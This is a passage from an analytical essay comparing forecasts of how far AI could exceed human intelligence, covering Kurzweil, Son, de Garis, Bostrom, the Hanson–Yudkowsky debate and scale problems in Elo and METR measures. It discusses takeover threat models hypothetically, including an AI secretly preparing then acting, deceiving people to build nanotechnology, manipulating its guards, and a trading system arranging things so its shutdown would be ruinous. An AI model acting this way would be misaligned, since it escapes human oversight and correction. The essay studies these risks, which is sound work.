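Bishop's last objection is that Loosemore and Goertzel never define how fast an explosion has to be. He adds that if humans do create an AGI, the only known case of one intelligent species creating another intelligence will have taken some 50,000 years. He finds it "quite a stretch" to go from that to 100H in a short but undefined time. He expects machine intelligence to develop further but doesn't know whether it will do so explosively. The complaint about the missing definition is fair, given that Loosemore and Goertzel would accept a century. The 50,000 years are weaker evidence, because people spent nearly all of that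 time without computers and were not trying to build an AGI. Bishop names no obstacle between 1H and 100H, so his doubts are about how soon machines would reach 100H and leave open whether they could.

### Kurzweil's billion and his later millions

Kurzweil is willing to go much further. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dates the Singularity to 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He gets this figure from a calculation about hardware:

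1. Reproducing what a human brain does takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (a one followed by sixteen zeros). Ten billion people therefore have about 10²⁶ between them.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all those brains together.
3. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation, which is a billion times $1,000.
4. One year's new computers will therefore perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

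Because the comparison is with everyone at once, the multiple for a single brain is ten billion times larger, or 10¹⁹. The multiple also depends on how much computation a brain is estimated to perform. Kurzweil says that simulating the brain in finer detail requires 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and by that figure the same computers are a million times more powerful than all humans instead of a billion. In a question-and-answer page about the book, he notes that some other estimates are a hundred times lower than his 10¹⁶, which would turn the billion into a hundred billion.

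Kurzweil calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and expects the software to come from studying how the brain works. He also expects machines to use their capacity better than people do, because they can share knowledge directly and always run at full power. AI Impacts' summary of his argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, also describes the billionfold figure as computing capacity and notes that he appears to accept the need for substantial progress in software. The introduction to *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, loses this distinction between capacity and intelligence and describes the claim as a billionfold expansion of the intelligence of "our human machine civilization".

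Kurzweil treats a billion times human as the threshold for the Singularity. He expects one year's new computers to match all human brains as soon as the early 2030s, but says this will not be the Singularity because it won't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. His calculation shows when the multiple would reach a billion, but it gives no reason why the change should become profound there and not at a thousand or a million. He also expects growth to continue past a billion. He predicts in the book's first chapter, which is online at The Kurzweil Library, that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than the unaided kind. The closest he comes to setting a ceiling is the capacity of the whole universe, which he puts at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, though he speculates that intelligence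 might spread to other universes and exceed that.

The date requires computing to get cheaper quickly. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ calculations per second in the early 2030s, depending on the type of hardware and whether people pool idle computers over the internet. Reaching 10²⁶ about fourteen years later takes twenty to thirty doublings, or one every six to eight months. That is faster than the yearly doubling he reports for his own time, although the rate can rise in his growth equation.

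The rate has been slower since then. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is a little over thirteen doublings, or one about every sixteen months, which matches the rate he gives in the book. Doubling every year for those eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 260,000. If his figures for the early 2030s are right and the sixteen-month rate continues, one year's new computers in 2045 will be between about 1,400 and 1.4 million times as powerful as all human brains. Even the higher figure is about 700 times smaller than a billion.

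Kurzweil nevertheless says that events have kept to schedule, and he keeps the date of 2045, but he has changed the multiple. He now predicts that people will connect their brains to computers, reach thousands of times their biological capacity in the 2030s, and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. This multiple is relative to one person's own mind, while the 2005 figure was relative to all of humanity. If the 2005 total were divided equally among ten billion people, each would have a billion times the capacity of their own brain, so the 2024 figure is two or three orders of magnitude lower. Kurzweil may not see it as a correction, because the 2005 prediction covers all the computers made in a year and the 2024 prediction covers only those that extend human minds.

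### Son's ten times and ten thousand times

Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted in October 2023 that AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than the sum of all human intelligence (CNN, 2023). In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that AGI would be one to ten times smarter than humans. AI News (2024) gives 2030 as the date for this and describes the top of the range as ten times the ability of an average person. Son added that by 2035 there could be an artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than humans. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence* (Daniel, 2024) makes the comparison with a single human.

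He used the figure of ten in both years, but the baseline shrank from everyone on Earth to one average person. If the intelligence of ten billion people adds up, the AGI he predicted in 2023 would be 100 billion times as intelligent as one person. That is ten million times the level he predicted eight months later for superintelligence, which was supposed to be more advanced than AGI. It seems more likely that he never meant the numbers to be precise than that his expectations fell enormously.

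Son looks past AGI because, he said, if it is not massively smarter than people, "then we don't need to change the way of living" (Robson, 2024, *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*). Quartz reports that he expects superintelligence, by contrast, to help with disease, war and even an approaching meteor. Loosemore and Goertzel also choose their level by how much it would change the world. They think a hundredfold increase is enough to transform it, while Son thinks a tenfold one might change little. Son also expects many AI models to work together like neurons in a brain, so his 10,000-fold figure may describe a whole network rather than one machine.

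Son's AGI is about ten times human level. The AI Futures Project's ASI is about 14 times the best human researcher if research taste keeps rising as it does within the human range. Both forecasters expect AI to go beyond these levels.

### De Garis's trillions of trillions

In his paper *The Artilect War*, de Garis claims that future machines he calls "artilects" (artificial intellects) will have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that carry up to 10 bits a second, or 10¹⁶ bits a second in total. He then imagines a handheld computer that stores one bit on each of about 10²⁴ atoms and can switch each atom 10¹⁵ times a second. He rounds the result to 10⁴⁰ bits a second, which is 10²⁴ times his figure for the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid could reach 10⁵² bits a second,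 or 10³⁶ times the brain.

These figures are estimates of how much computing matter might do if engineers could use every atom. According to de Garis, the machines would be intelligent only if we learn from neuroscience how brains produce intelligence. He says the top supercomputers of his day were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second but far from intelligent by human standards. A machine with 10²⁴ times the brain's bit rate therefore need not be 10²⁴ times as intelligent.

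Kurzweil makes the same point with an ordinary one-kilogram rock, whose particles change state so often that he puts its activity at about 10⁴² calculations per second. That is a hundred times more than de Garis's handheld artilect and 10²⁶ times more than a human brain. But none of this activity does useful work, because the atoms are arranged effectively at random.

De Garis's figures also vary between sources. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an earlier essay, he gives an asteroid-sized machine 10⁵⁵ bit flips a second, a thousand times more than in the paper, but the atom count and switching speed he gives there multiply to only 10⁵¹. He told Vice that a grain of sand with one bit on every atom would have "a billion or something" times the computing ability of the brain. A small grain has about 10¹⁹ atoms, and he assumes each one switches a trillion times a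 second, which would make the multiple a million billion. Errors of this size make his figures a poor guide to how far above human level machines would go, though they hardly affect his argument, because he only needs the numbers to be overwhelming.

### The figures on one baseline

The table converts all these figures to multiples of one human, using Kurzweil's round number of ten billion people where the original comparison is with all of humanity. It treats the average person as "human level", which may be wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

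| Stated figure | Original baseline | Multiple of one human | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son's AGI (2024): up to 10 | An average person | 10 | Intelligence |
| Loosemore and Goertzel: 100 to 1,000 | "Human level" | 100 to 1,000 | Mainly speed of thought |
| Son's superintelligence (2024): 10,000 | A human | 10,000 | Intelligence, perhaps of a network |
| Kurzweil (2024): "many millions" | A person's own mind | Millions | Largely computing power added to a mind |
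| Son's AGI (2023): 10 | All humans | 100 billion (10¹¹) | Intelligence |
| Kurzweil (2005): a billion | All humans | 10¹⁹ | One year's new hardware |
| De Garis, handheld: 10²⁴ | A human brain | 10²⁴ | Hardware |
| De Garis, asteroid-sized: 10³⁶ | A human brain | 10³⁶ | Hardware |

The lowest and highest figures are 35 orders of magnitude apart, mostly because some rows are counts of hardware or comparisons of a machine with all of humanity. The other rows range from 10 to 10,000, a spread of three orders of magnitude.

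The hardware figures are also compatible with much lower levels of intelligence, because the same computers can run one enormous mind or many smaller ones. Kurzweil's 10³⁵ calculations per second would be enough for 10¹⁹ human-level minds at ordinary speed, or for 10¹⁶ minds that each think a thousand times faster. In the second case, Kurzweil's billion could be correct without any machine being above 1,000H, the highest level Loosemore and Goertzel are willing to discuss.

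## Levels set by the power to decide humanity's future

Some writers care less about how intelligent a machine is than about whether it, or whoever controls it, could decide what happens to humanity. The level at which this becomes possible depends on the opposition as well as on the machine, so it is hard to state as a multiple of human intelligence.

### Bostrom's four levels

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the best-known account of this kind. He draws a curve for the ability of the most advanced machine over time and marks four points on it:

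1. At the human baseline, the machine matches a representative adult who has the information and technology available in developed countries. The "takeoff" begins here.
2. At the crossover, the machine's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement.
3. At the civilisation baseline, the machine matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.
4. At strong superintelligence, it vastly exceeds that combined ability, and the takeoff is complete.

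Bostrom fixes both baselines at about the year he was writing, so they don't rise if people later become more capable.

The crossover marks who is doing most of the work on the machine, while the other three points mark how able the machine is. If a small company builds the machine with little outside help, the machine could be doing most of the work while still far less able than humanity. If half the world's engineers are working on it, the crossover could come much later. The summary in *Superintelligence 6*, from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, places the crossover before the civilisation baseline, but adds that he probably meant the curve as an example rather than a prediction.

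Bostrom puts no number on strong superintelligence. If people's abilities added up, the civilisation baseline would be about ten billion times the human baseline, and strong superintelligence would be well above that. But people duplicate each other's work, misunderstand each other and spend most of their time on other things. A machine that avoided this waste could match humanity's results with much less than ten billion times one person's ability.

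He measures the takeoff all the way to strong superintelligence because he wants to know whether people would have time to respond, and whether one project could finish before its rivals started. For both questions, the important interval ends when the machine can outdo everyone else put together. Measuring only to the level of the best human would stop too early, because one genius cannot overpower the world. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

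A takeoff counts as complete once the machine reaches strong superintelligence. Bostrom says the machine might go on gaining ability afterwards, and the only firm limit he mentions in his growth model is the physics of information processing. He suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and an average human might be roughly as large as the gap between a human and a beetle or a worm, which is larger than the gap in Chalmers's comparison with a mouse.

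### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the power to take control a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". A project or machine with this advantage could set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

The advantage is a lead over rivals, so whether a machine has it depends on its rivals' abilities as well as its own. Bostrom illustrates this with a year-long takeoff in which one project starts six months ahead of the next. Each project needs nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Because growth is fastest at the end, the six-month head start produces an enormous lead in ability.

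He estimates how large a lead is realistic by looking at six military and space technologies, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites. The second country to develop each one was between one and sixty months behind the first. A takeoff of days or weeks would almost certainly be over within a gap like that, while one lasting decades would not. He thinks a takeoff of intermediate length might or might not be.

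The atomic bomb also shows that a large strategic lead does not require a large lead in intelligence. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and Bostrom says it may then have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. American physicists had started earlier, with more money and better facilities, but they were not ten times as intelligent as Soviet ones. The United States was also the world's largest economy and never tried to rule the world by force, so its example doesn't show that a small group with one good weapon could do so.

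### The abilities that would be enough

Bostrom doubts that a test score would be much help in judging a machine's power. Even if someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he says, nobody would know what it could do. He instead lists six tasks and calls great superiority at any of them a "superpower".

| Superpower | What a machine could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
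| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruit supporters and persuade governments or its own guards |
| Hacking | Take over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Develop weapons, surveillance and space travel |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence and hardware |

In one way this sets a very high bar. A machine has the superpower of intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. For strategising, social manipulation and hacking, its skill must be high relative to that of the agents it is up against, such as rival strategists or computer security experts. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of this chapter, also describes the superpowers as relative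 to other agents. Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can have each superpower at a time.

In another way the bar is low, because one superpower may lead to the rest. A machine that excels at AI research can build the skills it lacks, and one that excels at strategy can get people to build them. Bostrom is unsure whether a machine could have some of the superpowers for long without acquiring the others. He thinks a large collection of human-like minds might be superhumanly productive without being superhuman at strategy.

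In Bostrom's main takeover scenario, the AI improves itself to strong superintelligence, prepares in secret, and then acts openly. Because it gets so far ahead before it acts, the scenario doesn't show how little ability a takeover would need. A scenario he borrows from Yudkowsky is more useful for judging that. In it, an AI designs a primitive form of nanotechnology (machinery built from individual molecules) and gets commercial laboratories and a gullible person to help make it. Bostrom points out that only the design work needs more than human intelligence. A human came up with the plan, and people deceive each other online every day.

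Bostrom also asks how much ability an agent would need to settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe if nobody opposed it and it could take as long as it liked. He thinks a patient, united and careful humanity could do this with its present abilities, and perhaps could have started 20,000 years ago with stone axes and fire. If that is right, an agent needs superhuman intelligence to shape the distant future only if it has to overcome opponents or move quickly.

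### Thorstad's version

Thorstad also defines how far the growth must go by its consequences. It must continue at least until machines could upload everyone or make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will". He puts this at several orders of magnitude because he says most advocates expect that much growth. He doesn't derive a minimum from the tasks themselves, which don't obviously need that much.

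Bostrom thinks the first upload might take hundreds of scanning machines and great advances in imaging, but he treats uploading as something human researchers could achieve. Machines no more intelligent than those researchers could presumably do it too, given enough time. Much more intelligent machines might do it sooner, or be able to upload billions of people instead of one.

Whether machines could bring about the bad outcomes Thorstad describes depends on how well humanity can resist. "At will" is a strong condition because the machines would have to succeed even if people saw the danger and fought back. Irrelevance is easier to bring about than extinction, since people could lose their influence to a large population of machines that did most jobs a little better and more cheaply, even if no single machine were far above human level.

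### The case that much less would do

If copies of a human-level mind each think 10,000 times as fast as a person, about 900 of them can do as much thinking as the world's nine million researchers, and a million can do as much as ten billion people. By a simple count of hours, a million copies would reach Bostrom's civilisation baseline without any of them being better than human in quality, although they would still have to wait for experiments.

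In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky describes a race to create uploads where the winner finishes one day ahead. If nanotechnology has already made computers extremely powerful, the first working uploads might run at 10,000 times human speed. They could then do about 27 years of thinking in that day, and use it to make themselves faster still. Yudkowsky says he doesn't expect this to happen, and that early uploads running at a hundredth of human speed would have no such advantage. The scenario shows that a short lead can become decisive without a more intelligent kind of mind, but only if very fast hardware already exists.

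A machine might also need to be superior in only a few areas. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* suggests that excelling at warfare or financial trading could be enough if the machine could also outwit the people trying to stop it. A trading system might arrange its investments so that shutting it down would ruin powerful institutions, while leaving it running made them richer. The participant says such a threat needs nothing like "1000x-human-intelligence". That seems right, since people who weren't geniuses have held hostages and made themselves too dangerous to remove. Turning the threat into lasting control of the world would be harder, because the institutions would have a strong incentive to find a way to escape it.

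In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe but not necessarily enough to rule. He argues that an AI could gain a major strategic advantage through a few crucial capabilities, well before it was superintelligent in general. This is plausible because destroying things is usually easier than governing them, but it lowers the level of capability needed to cause a catastrophe more than the level needed to take control.

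### The case that opponents raise the bar

Hanson thinks control would take vastly more. He guesses that an AI growing from unimportance to world domination would have to increase its capability by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. (Sixty doublings are closer to eighteen orders of magnitude.) He is measuring total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so a machine able to take it over must have about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. The rest of the growth comes before the AI reaches human level, since he assumes it starts far below. He adds that it would face even more competition in a world already full of uploads.

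Yudkowsky replies that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the end, once the AI has nanotechnology. He expects some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, and more growth after that. He doesn't say how the critical point compares with human level, except that it probably comes well before the AI could write its own textbooks on AI, so his figures can't be converted into multiples of a human. They also measure how much an AI must improve to invent one technology that would let it grow quickly, whereas Hanson is asking how big a machine must be to outweigh the world.

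Hanson's figure of ten orders of magnitude would be too high if an attacker didn't have to overpower everyone at once. The rest of the world is divided, and most of its economic output has nothing to do with defence. But his other arguments don't depend on that figure. He says futurists tend to greatly overestimate how self-sufficient small groups are. Modern producers depend on suppliers all over the world, and small groups that trade remain far more capable than those that don't. A machine that left this network to compete alone would lose most of what makes producers powerful.

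Yudkowsky partly agrees. He doubts that anyone who received a modern computer in 1950 could have used it to take over the world, because the computer industry relies on a long chain of factories. He thinks a machine that could manufacture everything it needed, including copies of itself, would be much more dangerous, though its owner would still have to design weapons or some other means of governing. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether very compact, automated manufacturing is possible and how soon an AI could develop it. More intelligence would help with the design work, but building factories and obtaining materials would still take time.

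Technology also spreads. Hanson says that if one team has thirty insights its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, so the team's overall lead may be small. He adds that even being twice as good at one thing often gives little advantage. Yudkowsky answers that an organisation willing to pay for secrecy can keep its discoveries to itself, as the US National Security Agency does. Bostrom similarly notes that British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of modern encryption several years before academics published them. Yet Yudkowsky recalls a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the worst still took ten years to go out of business. He concedes that a small advantage might not let one firm capture a whole market, because real markets are inefficient.

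People may also fight back once they see what is happening. Hanson points out that if an AI took two years to grow powerful and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thinks a project could stay secret for two years, though with difficulty. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* accepts that a promising project would attract more effort but sees no reason to expect the project to rival the whole world in producing what it needs.

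These objections are strongest against the claim that a single machine could take over while others are close behind. A machine could be a thousand times as capable as any human and still have no decisive advantage if its rivals had AI nearly as good. The objections offer humanity much less reassurance. At the end of a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky remarked that even if progress were widely shared, people with biological brains would still be left behind. Shared technology could keep any one AI from ruling the others, but the AIs together could still make humans irrelevant, which is one of the outcomes on Thorstad's list.

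### Statements from 2025 and 2026

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. It describes superintelligence in terms of performance, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify how large the margin would have to be. Its reasons for a ban, however, concern the effects of superintelligence, including lost jobs, loss of control and possibly extinction.

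In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, who can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried.

If we count only hours of thought, Amodei's country is equal to 500 million people. That is a twentieth of ten billion, but more than fifty times the number of researchers in the world. His argument therefore doesn't require any individual mind to have a thousandfold advantage, though it does require the machines to work together. It leaves open what would happen if several such countries appeared at about the same time.

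### If the important level is far below the ceiling

Suppose a group of machines could take control once each was ten times as capable as the best human. Human control would then be equally at risk whether growth stopped at a hundred times or a billion times human level. Diminishing returns or physical limits would protect people only if they stopped growth before machines reached the tenfold level. With Chalmers's gains of 10 percent per generation, reaching that level takes 25 generations, about half as many as a hundredfold increase takes.

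Thorstad's scepticism is therefore only partly reassuring. Good evidence that intelligence will never grow by several orders of magnitude would count against the singularity hypothesis as he defines it, but machines might still become powerful enough to disempower humans.

A low threshold, however, is no reason to expect machines to go far beyond it. A takeover at ten times human level could happen without an intelligence explosion, for example if human engineers had improved the machines gradually over decades. Anyone who argues for a low threshold also has to show that a modest lead in ability would give machines power over people who have weapons, factories and AI systems of their own, and they can't infer that from a growth curve for intelligence, however high it goes.

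## Whether a thousandfold gap in intelligence can be measured

To call one mind a thousand times as intelligent as another, an author needs a unit of intelligence and a zero to count from, whereas calling it more intelligent only requires ranking the two. If two pupils score 40 and 80 percent on a maths test, the second is probably better at maths. But the scores don't show that she is twice as good, because a harder test might have given a different ratio.

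Intelligence scales lack a true zero, and without one, a score can't be called a multiple of another. Degrees Celsius, for example, are all the same size, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Measured from absolute zero, 20 degrees is about 3.5 percent hotter. Percentages also need a true zero, which is a problem for Chalmers's series of 10 percent improvements.

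Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI researchers don't even have an equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each additional unit would mean the same amount of improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes disagreement about what intelligence is from the problem of deciding what number to give each AI system, which would remain even if people agreed on how to rank them all.

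The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, which might provide a unit of measurement. By that definition, a machine that learned from a thousandth of the examples a person needs could count as a thousand times as intelligent. But its advantage might be far larger for some skills than for others, so a single figure would depend on how much weight each skill gets.

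### A factor of a hundred at chess

Chess has an agreed way to turn results into numbers. Elo ratings predict how two players will share the points in a game, with one point for a win and half a point each for a draw. The prediction depends only on the difference between their ratings. The scale is logarithmic, so every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten.

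| Lead in Elo points | Expected odds | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A player with an 800-point lead is therefore also 100 times as strong, if strength means the odds of scoring. Both descriptions predict the same results.

A thousandfold gap is ordinary on the odds scale. At his peak rating of 2,882, Magnus Carlsen was by that measure about a thousand times as strong as a club player rated 1,682. Few people would conclude that he was a thousand times as intelligent, and it is not even obvious that he was a thousand times as good at chess.

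### The case that intelligence grows slowly

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question Good's argument on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. His graph of the best chess programs' ratings since the 1980s was close to a straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its ability to design other machines.

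Felten turned this into a simple model in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten said nobody can be sure whether machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible given what computer scientists know about how much more can be achieved with more computing.

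Thorstad extends the argument beyond chess by citing a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows less than proportionally with inputs such as processing speed. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require the inputs to grow even faster.

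He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He says anyone who makes such a claim should first explain what they mean by "intelligence", and then why intelligence in that sense would bring a proportional ability to design machines, or the enormous powers that advocates attribute to superintelligence.

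### Ord's reply

Ord answers the kind of argument that Felten and Thorstad make, though he names neither. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. When Elo rises linearly, those odds therefore rise exponentially. It is equally fair to say that chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially, depending on the scale.

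Felten's readers had raised the same objection, and he responded in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the two scales make identical predictions, and that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by changing the scale. But he argued that Elo is the natural scale for chess, because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide and officials adopted Elo long before the debate about AI. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for sorting people, but not that the step from 1,200 to 1,400 is the same amount of chess skill as the step from 2,600 to 2,800.

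Felten's figures show how much the result depends on the choice of scale. He puts the improvement in chess programs at about 50 points a year. Since 120 points double the odds of winning, their strength doubled about every 2.4 years. He says computing power doubled every eighteen months, so each doubling came with about a 1.5-fold increase in strength. On the odds scale, then, strength grew exponentially but more slowly than computing power, and some of the growth came from better algorithms.

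If machine design followed this pattern, each doubling of a machine's intelligence would make it improve 1.5 times as fast. Intelligence would still grow more slowly than an exponential, but much faster than in Felten's model. Over a tenfold increase in time, it would multiply by about 260, instead of by roughly ten or twenty.

The odds scale also makes Thorstad's 33 million look less strange. Fifty years at 50 points a year would add 2,500 points, making programs about 1.8 million times as strong. That meets his first demand by giving the multiple a clear meaning, but not his second, because better odds at chess don't make a program proportionally better at designing machines or anything else that matters in an intelligence explosion.

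Ord's reply therefore shows that a straight line in Elo does not rule out an explosion, but it is no evidence that one will happen. It is also less effective against some of Thorstad's other examples, such as weather forecasting, where forecasters can measure their errors in degrees. Someone could rescale degrees too, but nothing about the weather gives them a reason to. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how quickly each system can produce a better one, which people could time in months without scoring either system.

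Changing the scale can't remove a real limit either. Felten noted that no player can be better than one who always makes the best move. A program that plays perfectly in half its games should get at least a quarter of the points against a perfect player, so its rating can be at most about 200 points lower. He cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3,600. That is 718 points above Carlsen's peak, or about 62 times his strength, so if both ratings are on the same scale, no machine could be a thousand times as strong as he was. Human and computer ratings come largely from separate competitions, so this figure is rough.

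### When infinity means very little

Some conclusions do hold on more than one scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Strength and its logarithm are similar, so if one goes to infinity by a certain date, the other does too. Researchers who disagree about which to use will therefore agree about whether the curve reaches infinity.

Similar measures of intelligence can differ on whether growth is faster than exponential, because a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm doesn't. They also give different multiples. A thousandfold rise in one measure, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, is only a doubling in its base-10 logarithm, from 3 to 6.

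Other pairs of measures differ because one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Ord's example is mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99 percent of its steps right fails about once every 100 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails about once every 1,000. At 100 percent, the mean time between failures is infinite, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes at a certain kind of task.

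Ord compares this to a problem in the physics of black holes. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild's equations contained an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used. No change of coordinates removed the infinity at the centre. A graph of AI progress could contain an infinity like the one at the edge, which comes from the choice of scale and disappears when someone plots the percentage of correct answers instead.

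In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten makes a related argument, assuming that every right answer is worth a fixed amount and every wrong answer is worth less. As an AI system's error rate falls, the value of its answers approaches a maximum, and most of the gain comes soon after it overtakes people. If people are wrong 5 percent of the time, a machine with a thousandth of their errors is right 99.995 percent of the time, which is only about 5 percent more right answers on single questions.

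A thousandfold reduction in error rate can be nearly worthless or decisive, depending on the work. It matters much more when one mistake ruins a long job. Someone who gets each step right 95 percent of the time has practically no chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. A machine with one thousandth of that error rate would succeed about 95 percent of the time.

### Two pictures of recent progress

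The non-profit METR tests AI systems and measures their "time horizon", the length of task a system completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. In 2024, Thorstad wrote that nobody had provided a plausible measure showing consistent exponential growth. METR's plot of time horizons, first published in 2025, appears to provide one.

Ord sees the time horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task METR tests, mostly routine professional work on a computer, at any length and with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

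A longer time horizon on tasks that a computer can check does not guarantee good judgement elsewhere. METR updated its evaluations in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on the original plot, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially now that METR has added much longer tasks. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

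The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one number, much as an IQ score combines results from different kinds of question. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, at 150. It therefore makes no sense to call GPT-5 one and a half times as capable as a system that scores 100.

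Epoch's index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. Epoch estimates a system's ability from its chance of answering questions correctly, using a curve like the one used in Elo ratings. METR fits the same sort of curve to the logarithm of task length, so steady progress on Epoch's index appears as repeated doubling on METR's graph.

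Treating the horizon as a literal amount of ability gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one upgrade would count as more progress than everything in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade was 1.3 doublings, while getting from one minute to Opus 4.5's horizon took more than eight.

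Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them, so a steady gain in ability could multiply the length of the tasks a machine can do. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so a machine that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. The two scales suit different questions, and neither directly measures intelligence.

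Even on METR's scale, equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that nearly all tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

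The same difficulty affects claims that progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Calling that roughly two years of progress in one year assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. The speed-up would be larger on a scale that stretched the top, and could disappear on one that compressed it.

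METR has doubts about the figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

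Agreement between the two measures is also weak evidence that progress accelerated. Both show a speed-up in 2024, but Lewis thinks the tests may explain it. From about then, both measures relied more on tests that distinguish more sharply between strong systems, so the same improvement in a system could raise its score more.

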